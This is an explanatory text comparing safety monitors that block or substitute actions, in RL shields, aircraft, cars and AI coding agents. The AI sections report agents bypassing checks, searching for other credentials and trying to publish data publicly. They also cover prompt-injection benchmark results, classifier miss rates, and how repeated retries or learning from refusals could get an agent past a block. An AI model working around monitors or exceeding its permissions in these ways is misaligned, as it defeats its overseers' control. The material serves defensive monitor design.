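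1. It checks whether the agent's policy would stay safe for the next N steps. If so, the agent's action goes through.
2. Otherwise, it copies the agent's estimates of how good each action is, for all states within reach.
3. It simulates many steps with a model of the environment. Whenever a simulated action is unsafe, the shield replaces it, and the program updates the copied estimates with the result.
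4. It chooses an action from the updated estimates, usually the one that now looks best.
5. Before the robot moves, the shield checks this action again and replaces it if it is unsafe.

Suppose a robot stands at a junction, five steps from a goal worth 100. The reward loses a tenth of its value with each step after the first, so the direct route is worth 100 · 0.9⁴ = 65.6 and an eight-step detour is worth 100 · 0.9⁷ = 47.8. Then somebody leaves a crate on the direct route, three steps from the junction. A shield that looks one step ahead doesn't intervene until the robot reaches the crate. It might then send the robot back one step, but the robot's old estimates of the routes' values would make it turn towards the crate again.

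With N = 3, the predictive shield detects the problem at the junction. In the simulation, the direct route forces the robot to turn back. Even if it turns back after a single step, it needs ten steps in total, so the route is worth only 100 · 0.9⁹ = 38.7. The detour now has the higher value, so the robot takes it straight away.

In grid experiments, Jin and colleagues found that a short prediction horizon can be enough to find the best path. The method also worked without further training when the real environment differed from the training environment. They argue that the copied estimates converge to the best values possible under the shield if the model is complete, the horizon covers every reachable state, the environment does not change and the learning settings are suitable. A shorter horizon takes less computing time but can lead to short-sighted choices.

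The predictive shield intervenes earlier than safety requires. At the junction, the first step towards the crate is harmless, but the shield overrides it because of what would follow. Its designers give up minimum interference to get better replacement actions.

The method also uses two models, one for simulation and one for safety. If the simulation model is wrong, the robot may take a poor route, but the final check still keeps it safe. If the safety model is wrong, for example because it omits the crate, the final check can pass a dangerous action. The method's robustness to change therefore applies to the agent's performance but not to errors in the safety model.

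### When the abstract model is wrong

The shields of Alshiekh and colleagues are only as reliable as the abstraction of the environment they are built from. A shield only has to work in environments that fit the abstraction, so the game used to construct it counts any other behaviour by the environment as a win for the agent. The program merges all such cases into a "paradise state", which the game never leaves and where every action counts as safe.

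Suppose the tank's inflow is actually 3 litres per second, although the abstraction assumes at most 2, and the shield reads the level to the litre. The agent opens the valve at 93 litres, and a second later the level is 96. Under the abstraction, it could be at most 95, so this first observed error moves the game into the paradise state. The guarantee ends there, and from then on the shield allows everything, including an open valve on a full tank.

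Once the shield is removed, the agent's behaviour depends on how it was trained. An agent trained under a pre-emptive shield has never experienced the effects of the forbidden actions. One trained under a post-posed shield with naive recording may have learned that unsafe actions are harmless, because the shield always replaced them. An agent like the PPO agent that needed an intervention on 82 per cent of steps would carry out most of its unsafe proposals. An agent that has learned from penalties is more likely to avoid unsafe actions.

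Other errors never contradict the abstraction. If the level sensor reads 5 litres too low, the shield lets the agent open the valve when the reported level is 93 litres but the tank holds 98. The tank can then overflow within three seconds, and neither placement of the shield detects this danger.

Brorholt and colleagues built a shield by dividing the possible states into small regions and simulating the system from several points in each region to see where it could go. If the simulations miss a possible movement, the model is inaccurate and the shield can allow a dangerous action. In one test, a player had to keep a ball bouncing by hitting it at the right moments. With 4 starting points per region, they found a run in which the ball stopped bouncing despite the shield. With 16 points, they found no failure in a million runs, even though the agent chose its actions at random to stress the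 shield.

They also tried a method that calculates a guaranteed outer limit on the ball's movement. This method makes the opposite error, because it can include movements that never happen. With a coarse time step, it classified even the starting state as unsafe, so no shield was possible. A finer time step produced a shield that was safe by construction, but the calculation took 41 hours, compared with 19 minutes for the simulations with 16 points per region on a grid of the same size.

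Designers can also monitor whether the model matches the system. Krasowski and colleagues describe work by Fulton and Platzer in which one monitor restricts the agent's actions while another compares the system's recent behaviour with the model. In a later version, the designers supply several candidate models, and the guarantee holds as long as at least one of them is correct throughout. For the tank, they could include a model with an inflow of 3 litres per second. The shield would forbid opening the valve when the tank holds more than 90 litres, until observations ruled that model out.

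## What have substituted actions done in aircraft and cars?

Automatic systems that override pilots and drivers have saved some people and injured others. After an accident, investigators can often use recorded data to work out what the system did and which part of its specification was wrong. In the cases below, the rule was usually sensible, and the errors were in a sensor, the system's model of its surroundings or the choice of replacement action.

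### Qantas flight 72

On 7 October 2008, an Airbus A330 with 315 people on board was cruising at 37,000 feet off Western Australia when its flight control computers suddenly pushed the nose down. The manoeuvre injured at least 110 passengers and nine crew members, 12 of them seriously. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) reconstructed the cause in *In-flight upset* (2011).

The computers protect the aircraft against stalling, which happens when the air meets the wing at too large an angle, called the angle of attack. If the measured angle passes a limit, the computers lower the nose, whatever the pilot commands, by moving surfaces on the tail called elevators.

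Three units supplied the angle. For most measurements the computers used the median of the three values, which a single faulty unit cannot distort much. Airbus chose another method for the angle of attack because sensors 2 and 3 sit close together on the right side of the fuselage. When the aircraft slips sideways, both can be wrong in the same way and outvote sensor 1. The computers therefore worked as follows:

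1. They normally used the average of sensors 1 and 2, and limited how fast this value could change.
2. If sensor 1 or 2 strayed too far from the median of all three, they used the last good value for 1.2 seconds.
3. If a sensor strayed for more than 1 second, they ignored its unit for the rest of the flight.
4. When the 1.2 seconds were over, they took the current average once, with no limit on the change and no comparison with the median.

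The flaw was in the fourth step. Unit 1 had begun to send brief false values, or spikes, and one was present exactly when a 1.2-second period ended. The table is based on an Airbus simulation that reproduced the recorded elevator movements.

| Moment | Sensor 1 | Sensor 2 | Value the computers used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the spikes | normal | normal | 2.3° |
| During the first spike | false | 2.3° | 2.3°, from memory |
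| 1.2 seconds after the first spike began | 50.6°, false | 2.3° | about 26°, the average |

Two protective functions reacted to the 26 degrees, one with 4 degrees of elevator movement and the other with 6. The captain immediately pulled back on his sidestick, but this had no effect for about 1.8 seconds. The aircraft pitched down and lost 690 feet, throwing almost everyone not wearing a seat belt to the ceiling. A second, milder pitch-down followed less than three minutes later.

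The captain had proposed nothing dangerous. The rule against stalling was right, and lowering the nose is the right response to a real stall. The error was in the computers' method for choosing which sensor to use. A monitor that could only block would at worst have ignored nose-up commands for a couple of seconds, and the aircraft would have stayed close to level flight. A system that only warned would have given a false alarm. Something similar had happened on 12 September 2006, when the same unit on the same aircraft developed the same fault and the crew received false stall warnings over half an hour, with no reported effect on the flight path. False warnings have drawbacks too. The crew of flight 72 described the constant alerts, which they could not silence, as a significant distraction.

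Airbus had limited the damage such errors could do, whether or not it found this one. Below 500 feet, the first function acts only after the angle has been too high for 2 seconds, which gives the computers time to reject a unit whose value has strayed for more than 1 second. The second function works only at high speed with the flaps and landing gear up. Above 30 degrees, the computers switch to a mode without the first function, so a larger false value would have done less harm.

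Airbus had introduced the flaw while redesigning the algorithm to fix a different problem found in flight tests, and reviews, simulations and tests in 1991 and 1992 did not detect it. According to the ATSB, this was the only such event in more than 28 million flight hours on the A330 and A340, a rate below 3.6 in 100 million hours. That rate is within the range that the certification guidance allows for "hazardous" failures, so the system met its safety target even though 119 people were injured. Airbus has since redesigned the algorithm again.

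### The Boeing 737 MAX

The Boeing 737 MAX had a system called MCAS that also pushed the nose down in response to false angle-of-attack data. It is only a related case because MCAS added its own commands and did not check or reject the pilots' commands. It did this by turning the horizontal stabiliser, a large surface on the tail. The pilots' elevator commands still took effect, but a stabiliser that has moved far enough can overpower the elevators.

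MCAS used one angle-of-attack sensor at a time, although the aircraft had two. The pilots could interrupt it with the trim switches on the control column, but it could start again a few seconds after they released them. It restarted repeatedly on Lion Air flight 610 in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 in March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, and 346 people died.

The Lion Air aircraft had flown with the same fault the day before. The crew on that flight switched off the electric trim, which also stopped MCAS, and landed safely although the false stall warning continued. As with the two Qantas flights, the same false data did far less harm when no automatic system moved the controls in response. A blocking monitor would have had to check MCAS's own commands before they reached the stabiliser, because there was no pilot command to reject. Boeing's revised version compares both sensors,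 acts only once for each high reading, and limits how far it can move the stabiliser.

### Recovering an F-16 from a dive

Auto GCAS, the F-16's ground collision avoidance system, is a Simplex design with a human pilot as the nominal controller. It predicts the path of a recovery manoeuvre from the aircraft's present state and compares it with a stored terrain map. Just before it would be too late for the manoeuvre to work, an autopilot rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g.

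An unconscious pilot can't hear a warning, and blocking the pilot's commands would leave the aircraft in its dive, so the monitor has to substitute its own commands. In two 2020 cases reported by Popular Science, F-16 pilots lost consciousness under high acceleration, and the system took over at about 2,600 and 4,000 feet above the ground. Both pilots regained consciousness during the pull-up and helped complete it.

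The official count, in the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, is 11 aircraft and 12 pilots saved since September 2014. The manufacturer's count, in Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, is 12 F-16s and 13 pilots. Neither page is dated, so one may be older than the other. The Aviationist's *U.S. Air Force Credits AGCAS For Saving F-22s And Their Pilots* (2022) adds three F-22s to 12 F-16s, but Popular Science's *How software saved a stealth fighter jet—and its pilot—from crashing in Alaska* describes only one of the F-22 cases as completely confirmed. Counting a save requires judging what would have happened otherwise, which is easier when the pilot was unconscious than when the pilot was disoriented and might still have pulled up.

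Preventing collisions was only the third priority in the design. Skoog, in *Flight Testing ACAT/FRRP*, gives the order:

1. Do no harm. The system may manoeuvre only if it is reasonably certain that this will not make the situation worse.
2. Do not impede the pilot's mission, which requires flight free of nuisance activations.
3. Prevent collisions.

*Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System design, integration, & flight test* likewise ranks preventing nuisance warnings above recovering the aircraft. Fighter pilots often fly low on purpose, and they can override a system that keeps interfering. Lyons, Ho and colleagues found that test pilots' trust depended partly on whether the system avoided nuisance activations and recovered the aircraft much as a pilot would have preferred.

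Acting at the last moment serves the second priority, because a pilot who is flying low deliberately will nearly always have pulled up by then. The engineers measured the margin in seconds rather than feet because the same height gives less time in a steep dive than in a shallow one. At 200 metres per second, for example, 1.5 seconds corresponds to 300 metres in a vertical dive but only about 52 metres in a dive of 10 degrees. In the tests over smooth terrain that Skoog describes, crews began with a margin of at least 4 seconds and reduced it to no less than 1.5.

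Waiting leaves the system little room for error. If the map shows a ridge as lower than it is, or the aircraft climbs less steeply than the model predicts, the recovery starts too late. The design therefore includes uncertainty estimates and continuous data checks.

*Nuisance-free Ground Collision Avoidance Design with Adaptive Exponential Control Barrier Functions* (2025) takes "do no harm" to mean that the recovery manoeuvre must not injure the pilot, damage the aircraft's structure or lead to uncontrollable flight, and must allow the pilot to intervene. The captain of Qantas 72 could not intervene while the false reading lasted.

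Auto GCAS also has the advantage that pulling up is a good replacement in almost every situation where it might act, because there is nearly always empty sky above an aircraft that is about to hit the ground. Few other systems have a replacement that works in so many situations, and road vehicles have none.

The US Air Force's Air Combat Command reports 1,670 automatic recoveries without a failure on 103 test flights. If these recoveries were independent and typical of real use, we can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than about 1 recovery in 560 fails. The tests included too few recoveries to reveal a flaw as rare as the one in the A330.

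### Automatic emergency braking

Automatic emergency braking provides the best statistics on substitution, because millions of cars have it and many similar cars do not. When the driver keeps going towards a vehicle ahead, the system applies the brakes. Some cars only warn the driver, which allows a direct comparison between warning and braking.

In 2017 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body that US insurers fund, published such a comparison using police reports of rear-end crashes.

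| Equipment | Hitting the car in front | Being hit from behind |
|---|---|---|
| Warning only | 27% less often | 13% less often |
| Warning and automatic braking | 50% less often | 20% more often |

Cars that could brake by themselves therefore avoided nearly twice as large a share of collisions with the car in front as cars that only warned. They were also hit from behind more often, like the cart in the earlier example that was hit when it braked. If a car without either system is equally likely to hit the car in front and to be hit from behind, the total still falls by about 15 per cent, since (0.5 + 1.2)/2 = 0.85. The police reports do not establish that automatic braking caused the extra collisions from behind. Drivers who buy such equipment may also differ from other drivers, although the researchers compared versions of the same car models.

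False activations are harder to count. In October 2021 Tesla recalled almost 12,000 cars after a software update disrupted communication between two onboard chips. The cars could misjudge the speed of other vehicles and brake when no collision was imminent. The error was in the measured speeds, not in the rule or the response. In February 2022 the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, opened an investigation into about 1.7 million Hondas after 278 complaints that cars had braked with nothing in the way. Six complaints mentioned a collision with minor injuries. Such complaints are allegations, and a driver who saw no obstacle may have overlooked one, but many drivers who experience a false activation never complain.

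A false warning would have startled these drivers without slowing their cars. A monitor that only blocked acceleration would have made the cars coast, which gives the driver behind more time but rarely prevents a collision with a stationary car. The crash figures suggest that the alarm is right often enough in ordinary traffic for braking to reduce expected harm. But these figures are averages over many designs, so a particular model with a faulty sensor could still do more harm than good.

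### The Cruise robotaxi

Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, operated driverless taxis in San Francisco. On 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise taxi, which also hit her. The taxi stopped, but Fortune (2024) reported that it then misclassified the collision as a side impact and began to pull over with the woman underneath, dragging her 20 feet and severely injuring her.

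Exponent, an engineering firm that Cruise hired to investigate, found that the taxi had correctly detected and tracked both the woman and the other car before the impact, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024). Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* lists three errors the taxi made after the impact: it failed to detect where the woman was, misidentified which part of the car had hit her, and was mistaken about its own position. These errors caused it to keep moving instead of making an emergency stop.

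After a crash, the taxi was meant to replace its normal trip with pulling over. This makes sense after a minor side impact, because a car that stays in a traffic lane can cause another collision. But the specification was wrong in two places. The car's picture of its surroundings omitted the person underneath, and the rule for choosing the manoeuvre let the car move without first confirming that nobody was underneath, which would have required looking for people in more places than the road ahead.

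If a monitor had blocked the pull-over, the taxi would have stayed where it was. The first impact would still have injured the woman, but the taxi would not have dragged her. A warning to remote staff would have helped only if the taxi had waited for their answer. Standing still was a real no-op here, at least for a few minutes, but the designers' fallback moved the taxi because of a mistaken classification.

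### When stopping is the problem

A driverless car that stops and waits whenever it is unsure can obstruct other traffic. This happened in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, when a power cut put out the traffic lights across a large part of the city. Many of Waymo's driverless taxis stopped at junctions and blocked other vehicles, and Waymo suspended its service.

Waymo explained that its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns, but sometimes request confirmation from remote staff. During the power cut, so many cars sent requests at once that the responses were delayed. Waiting a few seconds at a dark junction is cautious for a single car. The mistake was assuming that only a few cars would need help at the same time.

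An invented example shows how quickly such an assumption can fail. Suppose that remote staff can answer 20 requests a minute, and that a power cut raises the number of requests from 10 a minute to 100. After ten minutes, 800 cars are waiting. Even if no more requests arrive, the staff need another 40 minutes to answer them all. Any shared source of help has a limit on how many requests it can handle in a given time.

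In this case a monitor that blocked every uncertain move would have made things worse, since the cars had already stopped. The useful substitute was to cross the junction slowly, in turn, as many of the cars did on their own. The existing design already included warning a human, and the delay arose at that step. No fixed instruction about stopping suits both incidents, because the Cruise taxi should have stayed where it was and the Waymo cars should have moved on.

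### Why the cases cannot settle the comparison

Accident investigators choose cases because somebody was hurt or nearly hurt. Harm from a false substitution is visible because an aircraft dives or a car brakes for no reason, and a recorder shows that the computer caused it. When envelope protection prevents a stall, or a monitor blocks a command that would have caused a crash, the journey continues and there is usually nothing to investigate. Harm from a monitor that did too little is also easy to attribute to the pilot or driver. The cases therefore show how substitution fails, but not how often it fails compared with blocking.

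The ATSB's figure of one false pitch-down in 28 million flight hours shows how often the protection intervened wrongly, but not how many crashes it prevented. A single prevented crash of a full airliner in the same period would outweigh the injuries on flight 72. The Air Force reports crashes that Auto GCAS prevented, but says much less about unnecessary recoveries in everyday service. Only emergency braking has comparable data on both benefits and harms, and those data compare it with a warning or no system, because hardly any cars have a version that only blocks acceleration.

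The record also depends on what operators disclose. According to Fortune, Cruise at first told some regulators that its taxi had stopped after hitting the woman, and left out that it had then dragged her. Cruise says this was among the reasons California's Department of Motor Vehicles gave for suspending its driverless permits. The law firm Quinn Emanuel later investigated Cruise's dealings with the authorities, but Smith (2024) notes that the firm's clients included both Cruise and GM. The account of the taxi's errors also comes from a firm that Cruise paid, although the findings were unfavorable to Cruise.

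## Should an AI agent's tool call or answer be blocked or rewritten?

Software agents look like the best case for blocking, because a blocked email or payment usually changes nothing, and staff can still approve it later. The main exception is when blocking interrupts a sequence of actions. For example, if an agent takes a website offline to update it and the monitor then blocks the command that restarts it, the site stays down.

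A blocked call is close to a no-op for the outside world. But the agent reads the refusal and may propose something else, so the containment argument for pure removal applies only to the blocked call, not to the whole run.

### How agents react to obstacles

Claude Code is a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* includes two examples, adapted from an internal incident log, of what the agent did when something stood in its way:

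- A deployment command failed a preliminary check, so the agent ran it again with an option that skips the check.
- An authentication error interrupted a task, so the agent searched configuration files for other credentials.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a third case, in which an agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive and then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. In all three cases, the second proposed action was more dangerous than the first. The agents were responding to ordinary errors, but an agent that tries to work around an error may also try to work around a refusal.

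Designers cannot use records of an agent working without a monitor to predict its reaction to a block, because two agents may differ only after a block, as in Ray's earlier example. Suppose two assistants have the same unmonitored records, each proposing one forbidden payment per run, and the monitor misses a tenth of such payments. After a block, the first assistant ends its run, while the second tries one more forbidden payment. The first causes harm in 10 per cent of runs and the second in 1 − 0.9² = 19 per cent.

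Ray also measured the effect on a real agent using AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent does banking, messaging, travel and office tasks while the data it reads contains instructions planted to divert it. A small language model drove the agent. Another model scored each proposed call, and the gate dropped every call whose score reached a threshold. Each column of the table covers 949 runs.

| | No gate | Lighter gate | Stricter gate |
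|---|---|---|---|
| Calls blocked | 0% | 12% | 78% |
| Successful attacks | 45 (4.7%) | 30 (3.2%) | 4 (0.4%) |
| Tasks completed | 25.4% | 24.3% | 18.0% |

The stricter gate prevented most attacks, but it blocked nearly four in five calls to do so. On the office tasks, where no attack succeeded even without a gate, it lowered the completion rate from 26.4 to 16.3 per cent. The lighter gate had little effect on task completion, but its effect on attacks was not statistically significant.

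Ray then reran the 389 cases from the other three groups of tasks and compared each case with and without a gate.

| | Attack succeeded only without the gate | Attack succeeded only with the gate |
|---|---|---|
| Stricter gate | 34 | 5 |
| Lighter gate | 29 | 22 |

Ray attributes the cases in the right-hand column to blocks that divert the agent to another course of action, on which an attack succeeds. Some of these cases may be due to chance, because results varied between the two experiments. The same 389 cases produced 45 and then 38 successful attacks without a gate, and 4 and then 9 with the stricter gate. The stricter gate did prevent attacks on balance, since its 34 to 5 result is too lopsided to be chance. The lighter gate's 29 to 22 result is compatible with no effect.

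Blocking more calls did not always stop many more attacks. A gate with a third scoring model blocked up to 35 per cent of calls on the banking tasks, but successful attacks fell only from 12 to 9 in 144 runs, and the completion rate fell from 41 to 33 per cent.

A monitor can block fewer acceptable calls if it uses the history of the run so far. Ray worked out the best possible gates for a two-step model in which the agent may retry, with a limit of 5 per cent on the probability of an unsafe run. A gate that used the full history blocked 0.55 acceptable calls per run on average. A gate that used only the current score and step blocked 0.86, and one with a single fixed threshold blocked 1.14.

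### What to tell the agent after a block

Claude Code's auto mode replaces most requests for the user's approval with a classifier, a second model that checks commands before they run. When the classifier blocks a command, the agent receives the refusal as the result of its call, with an instruction to find a safer approach and not to work around the block. After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, the program asks the user. Anthropic calls this approach "deny-and-continue". Its advantage is that a false alarm usually leads to one retry instead of ending the session. In tests, the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4 per cent of 10,000 real calls by employees.

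The classifier also missed 17 per cent of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be from about 9 to 30 per cent. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) has not agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history.

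The limits on repeated blocks matter because every retry is another chance of a miss. If each attempt had an independent 17 per cent chance of getting through, the probability that at least one succeeds would be

- 1 − 0.83³ = 43 per cent after three attempts, and
- 1 − 0.83²⁰ = 98 per cent after twenty.

Real attempts are not independent. Retries are less dangerous if the classifier rejects the same command every time, and more dangerous if the agent learns from the refusals how to phrase a command that passes.

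When an action is blocked, the agent usually receives only the name of the rule it broke, such as "Data Exfiltration", according to Anthropic's current product documentation, *permission modes*. A short reason gives the agent less information for getting around the rule, but also less help in finding an acceptable alternative.

Some blocks prompt the agent to clarify its proposal. The classifier rejects a command that deletes a whole folder if the command identifies the folder only by a variable whose value the classifier cannot see. When the agent repeats the command with the exact path written out, this block no longer applies, and the monitor can check the command that will run. A substituting monitor would have had to guess the path.

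The documentation also describes a change for unattended runs. Originally, the program ended the run when the number of blocked actions reached a limit and nobody was there to ask. Now it still blocks the action but lets the agent keep working. This saves runs that false alarms would have ended, but it also lets an agent that is looking for a way around the rule keep trying. Ending the run guaranteed containment from that point on, whereas containment now depends on the classifier catching every later attempt.

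### Changing a tool call

Rewriting a tool call produces an action that nobody proposed. Suppose an assistant tries to email a confidential contract to an outside lawyer, but a rule allows attachments only to company addresses. If the monitor substitutes the most similar permitted address, it could send the contract to a colleague with the same surname as the lawyer.

Rewriting a command can go wrong even when the new command looks more cautious. If an agent proposes to delete a folder permanently, a monitor might archive it instead. This protects against accidental deletion. But if the folder holds personal data that a customer asked the company to erase, the company still has that data, and the agent may report that it deleted everything.

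The damage depends partly on whether the agent knows about the change. In the earlier payment assistant example, the agent proposes to pay a 5,000-dollar invoice, but the rule limits each transfer to 1,000 dollars.

| Monitor's response | Money sent | What the assistant might do next |
|---|---|---|
| Blocks and reports it | 0 | Leaves the invoice open and asks staff |
| Pays 1,000 and reports success | 1,000 | Marks the invoice as paid and tells the supplier so |
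| Pays 1,000 and reports the change | 1,000 | Records that 4,000 is still due, or proposes four more transfers of 1,000 |

If a monitor changes an action without telling the agent, the agent plans its next steps from a false belief about what it did. Its later errors can pass every check because each action looks normal by itself. Telling the agent about the change avoids this, but also shows it a version of the action that passes the check. In the last row, four more transfers would obey the rule but defeat its purpose. Blocking the action also gives the agent information, but doesn't carry out the first of the smaller transfers.

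Computer security researchers met the same problem in edit automata, the monitors that hold back a program's actions and may release them later. This works only if the monitor can feign an action, which means preventing it without the program noticing. Ould-Slimane, Mejri and Adi (2009), in *Using Edit Automata for Rewriting-Based Security Enforcement*, point out that not every action can be feigned, and that the program must also remain in a coherent state. In their example, a rule says that whenever a program increases a number, it must send the new value immediately afterwards. The program works as follows:

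1. It sets x to 3 and y to 4.
2. If x is greater than 1, it increases y by 1.
3. If y is greater than 4, it sends y.

Without the monitor, the program increases y to 5 and sends it, which obeys the rule. The monitor can't determine in advance whether the program will send y, so it holds back the increase and lets the program continue. But y is still 4, so the program never sends anything, and the monitor never releases the increase. The monitor has prevented a valid run because the program acted on the old value of y, with no indication that the increase had been held back.

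Ould-Slimane and colleagues solve this by rewriting the program before it runs, so that it tests whether y + 1 is greater than 4 and, if so, increases y and sends it in a single step. This requires access to the program's conditions. A language model has no such list to edit, so the nearest equivalent is to tell it what happened. Otherwise the monitor has to keep hiding the change in everything the agent reads later, including the bank balance and the supplier's reminders.

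Current products allow rewriting. Claude Code, for example, lets users install hooks, scripts that run at set points in a session. According to Anthropic's documentation, some hooks can change a tool call's input before the call runs, or its result before the model reads it. Anthropic suggests using these hooks to remove sensitive details. Hooks can also add a note to the text the model reads, which designers could use to tell the model about a change. Removing an account number from an email is among the safer rewrites because the remaining text is all the agent's own, but it can still fail, for instance if the recipient needed the number to make a refund.

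Rewriting also makes the order of checks matter. If a script changes a call after a monitor approves it, the monitor hasn't approved the call that actually runs. Anthropic explains that Claude Code can therefore deny an action if a hook changes its input after the classifier's review. A designer who combines several monitors needs a similar rule to ensure that the last check applies to the final version.

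### Rules that stop, correct or ask

Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, leave the choice of response to the person who writes the rule. AgentSpec is a small language in which each rule names an event, the conditions to check and the response. In one example, the event is a money transfer, the condition is that the recipient is not a family member, and the response is to ask the user. The language offers four responses:

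- **Stop.** The agent's task ends.
- **Ask.** The user decides whether the action goes ahead.
- **Run a predefined action.** The rule's author has chosen the action in advance.
- **Re-plan.** The model learns which rule it was about to break and proposes a corrective action.

The monitor makes the substitution only in the third response. In the fourth, the agent writes the replacement itself, as it does after a visible block.

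The tests used different responses for different systems. In the published example for a simulated household robot, a rule stops the agent before it pours water onto a laptop. Stopping suits a robot that can safely stand still. Without rules, the robot carried out up to 79 per cent of the dangerous tasks, depending on the type of hazard. With rules, it carried out none, and its success on safe tasks fell from 58.6 to 54.3 per cent. For a simulated self-driving car, the rules instead changed driving parameters, for example by increasing the distance to the vehicle ahead, and the car complied with traffic law in all the tested scenarios.

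For an agent that writes and runs code, programs flagged by the rules were sent to a person for inspection instead of being blocked outright. Across 25 types of risk, the rules flagged 333 programs. The researchers inspected them and let 58 (17 per cent) run because they were harmless. In four of the 25 types, every flagged program was harmless. Blocking would have stopped all 58 harmless programs, whereas asking a person let them run but required 333 inspections.

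Wang and colleagues wrote these rules by hand from descriptions of the same risks they then tested, so the figures are weak evidence of how well such rules handle risks their author has not thought of. When OpenAI's model o1 wrote the rules from a few examples, the rules identified only about 71 per cent of the robot's risky actions and, for the car, prevented violations in five of eight scenarios.

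### Asking a person

Referring an action to a person blocks it until that person decides, and it needs no replacement action. It protects the user only if the person reads the request. The researchers who inspected the 333 programs examined each one carefully, but most users of coding agents apparently don't examine requests that way. Anthropic reports that users approve 97 per cent of Claude Code's permission requests. Most of these requests are probably harmless, so the figure alone doesn't prove carelessness. But users reject 39 per cent of the agent's proposed plans, which suggests that they pay attention when a request is rarer and covers more.

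An experiment with 1,053 paid testers gives more direct evidence. Partway through a coding session, the organisers replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command.

| | Dangerous commands stopped |
|---|---|
| Testers | 143 of 1,053 (13.6%) |
| Auto mode's classifier | 937 of 1,053 (89%) |

The classifier stopped 800 commands that the testers approved, and the testers stopped 6 that the classifier allowed. The testers also became less careful over time, stopping about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. They had less to lose than ordinary users because they were not working on their own projects. The company was also testing its own product.

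Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Of the sessions with manual approval, 6.3 per cent contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. A model graded the severity. Users chose their own mode, and the sample included only flagged sessions, so the difference may partly reflect who uses each mode and for what.

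Auto mode did much worse in an outside test. According to besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, a secondary account, researchers from HKUST and ETH Zurich tried it on 128 scenarios, such as cancelling jobs and cleaning up files. It let through 115 of 142 dangerous actions (81 per cent) and blocked 22 of 111 harmless ones (20 per cent). The scenarios varied how precisely the user's instruction named its target, whereas the commands shown to the paid testers were plainly dangerous. The 115 may include actions that the classifier never checked, because auto mode lets the agent edit files inside its project without a review. A classifier can therefore outperform an inattentive user and still be unreliable at deciding what an ambiguous instruction permits.

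Designers can make human review more useful by asking less often and about larger decisions. Anthropic still recommends that people review risky changes to production systems themselves. Under Anthropic's documented rules, "you can force-push" does not lift a block on overwriting shared code history, because the user must also name the branch. The approval normally covers one action and does not extend to similar ones.

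### Refusing or limiting an answer

An unsafe answer, like an unsafe tool call, can be blocked or rewritten, but the person who receives the rewritten answer is usually the one who asked. OpenAI long trained its models either to comply fully or to refuse, depending on the user's apparent intention. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) shows how brittle this approach was. OpenAI's model o3 fully answered a request for the electrical details of a firing circuit for pyrotechnics when it sounded like an engineering exercise, but refused to give the same details when the request sounded slightly more suspicious.

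For GPT-5, OpenAI changed the training so that it judges the answer instead of the apparent intention. The model learns to choose between three kinds of response: a full answer, a limited answer without operational detail, and a refusal that gives a reason and suggests alternatives. If the user states an intention to cause harm, the model should refuse even general information. During training, each answer receives the reward

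r = h · s,

where h is its helpfulness and s its compliance with the safety policy, both between 0 and 1. Helpfulness can come from doing what the user asked or from offering a useful alternative. The following scores are invented.

| Answer to a request that could serve good or bad ends | s | h | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full instructions | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Bare refusal | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| General guidance, with reasons for the limits | 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
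| The same guidance with one detail too many | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.63 |

The formula rewards the model for helping within the limits rather than just refusing. But because the formula multiplies the two scores, a slightly unsafe answer can earn more than a fully compliant one, as in the last row. How well the training works therefore depends on how severely the grader penalizes borderline violations.

Yuan and colleagues tested safe completions on about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT users, with four answers to each. They compared o3 with GPT-5, and they compared two experimental models that differed only in safety training. Safe completions made answers safer on requests with both good and bad uses, and about equally safe on openly malicious ones. The remaining violations were less severe, and the answers were more helpful. OpenAI evaluated its own models, partly with another model as grader. The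 helpfulness scores cover only the answers the grader rated safe, so two models' averages can refer to different sets of answers.

With safe completion, the model that reads the request also writes the limited answer, so no monitor has to guess what the user wanted, which is the main problem with rewriting a tool call. In the published example, GPT-5 also states which details it is leaving out, so the user knows to look for them elsewhere. If it left them out silently, a technician might mistake an incomplete safety procedure for a complete one.

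Unlike methods that replace refusals with other safe content, *ALTSTEER* (2026) keeps the refusal but words it to explain the decision and offer a constructive alternative. When a request has no safe version, the user still gets a clear refusal and a suggestion for what to do instead.

### Passing a request to another model

A service can also pass a flagged request to a different model, for example a less capable one with less dangerous knowledge. This is substitution, because the user receives an answer that the first model did not write. It helps most when the flag is a false alarm. Suppose 95 of 100 flagged requests are harmless, and the second model's answer gives each of these users 0.7 units of benefit, compared with none from a refusal, for a total of 66.5 units. If a harmful answer does 100 units of damage, and the second model gives one to a fraction q of the five harmful requests,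 the expected damage is 500q units. Rerouting is better than refusing only if q is below about 13 per cent.

The user also needs to know about the switch, because someone who relies on the first model to check a contract may trust the second model's weaker answer just as much. The second model has a harder job in the middle of an agent's task, because it has to take over the first one's unfinished work, much like a Simplex fallback controller. If the first model has moved half the records from an old database to a new one, a weaker replacement may not be able to finish the transfer or undo it. A block would at least leave both databases as they are until somebody can check them.
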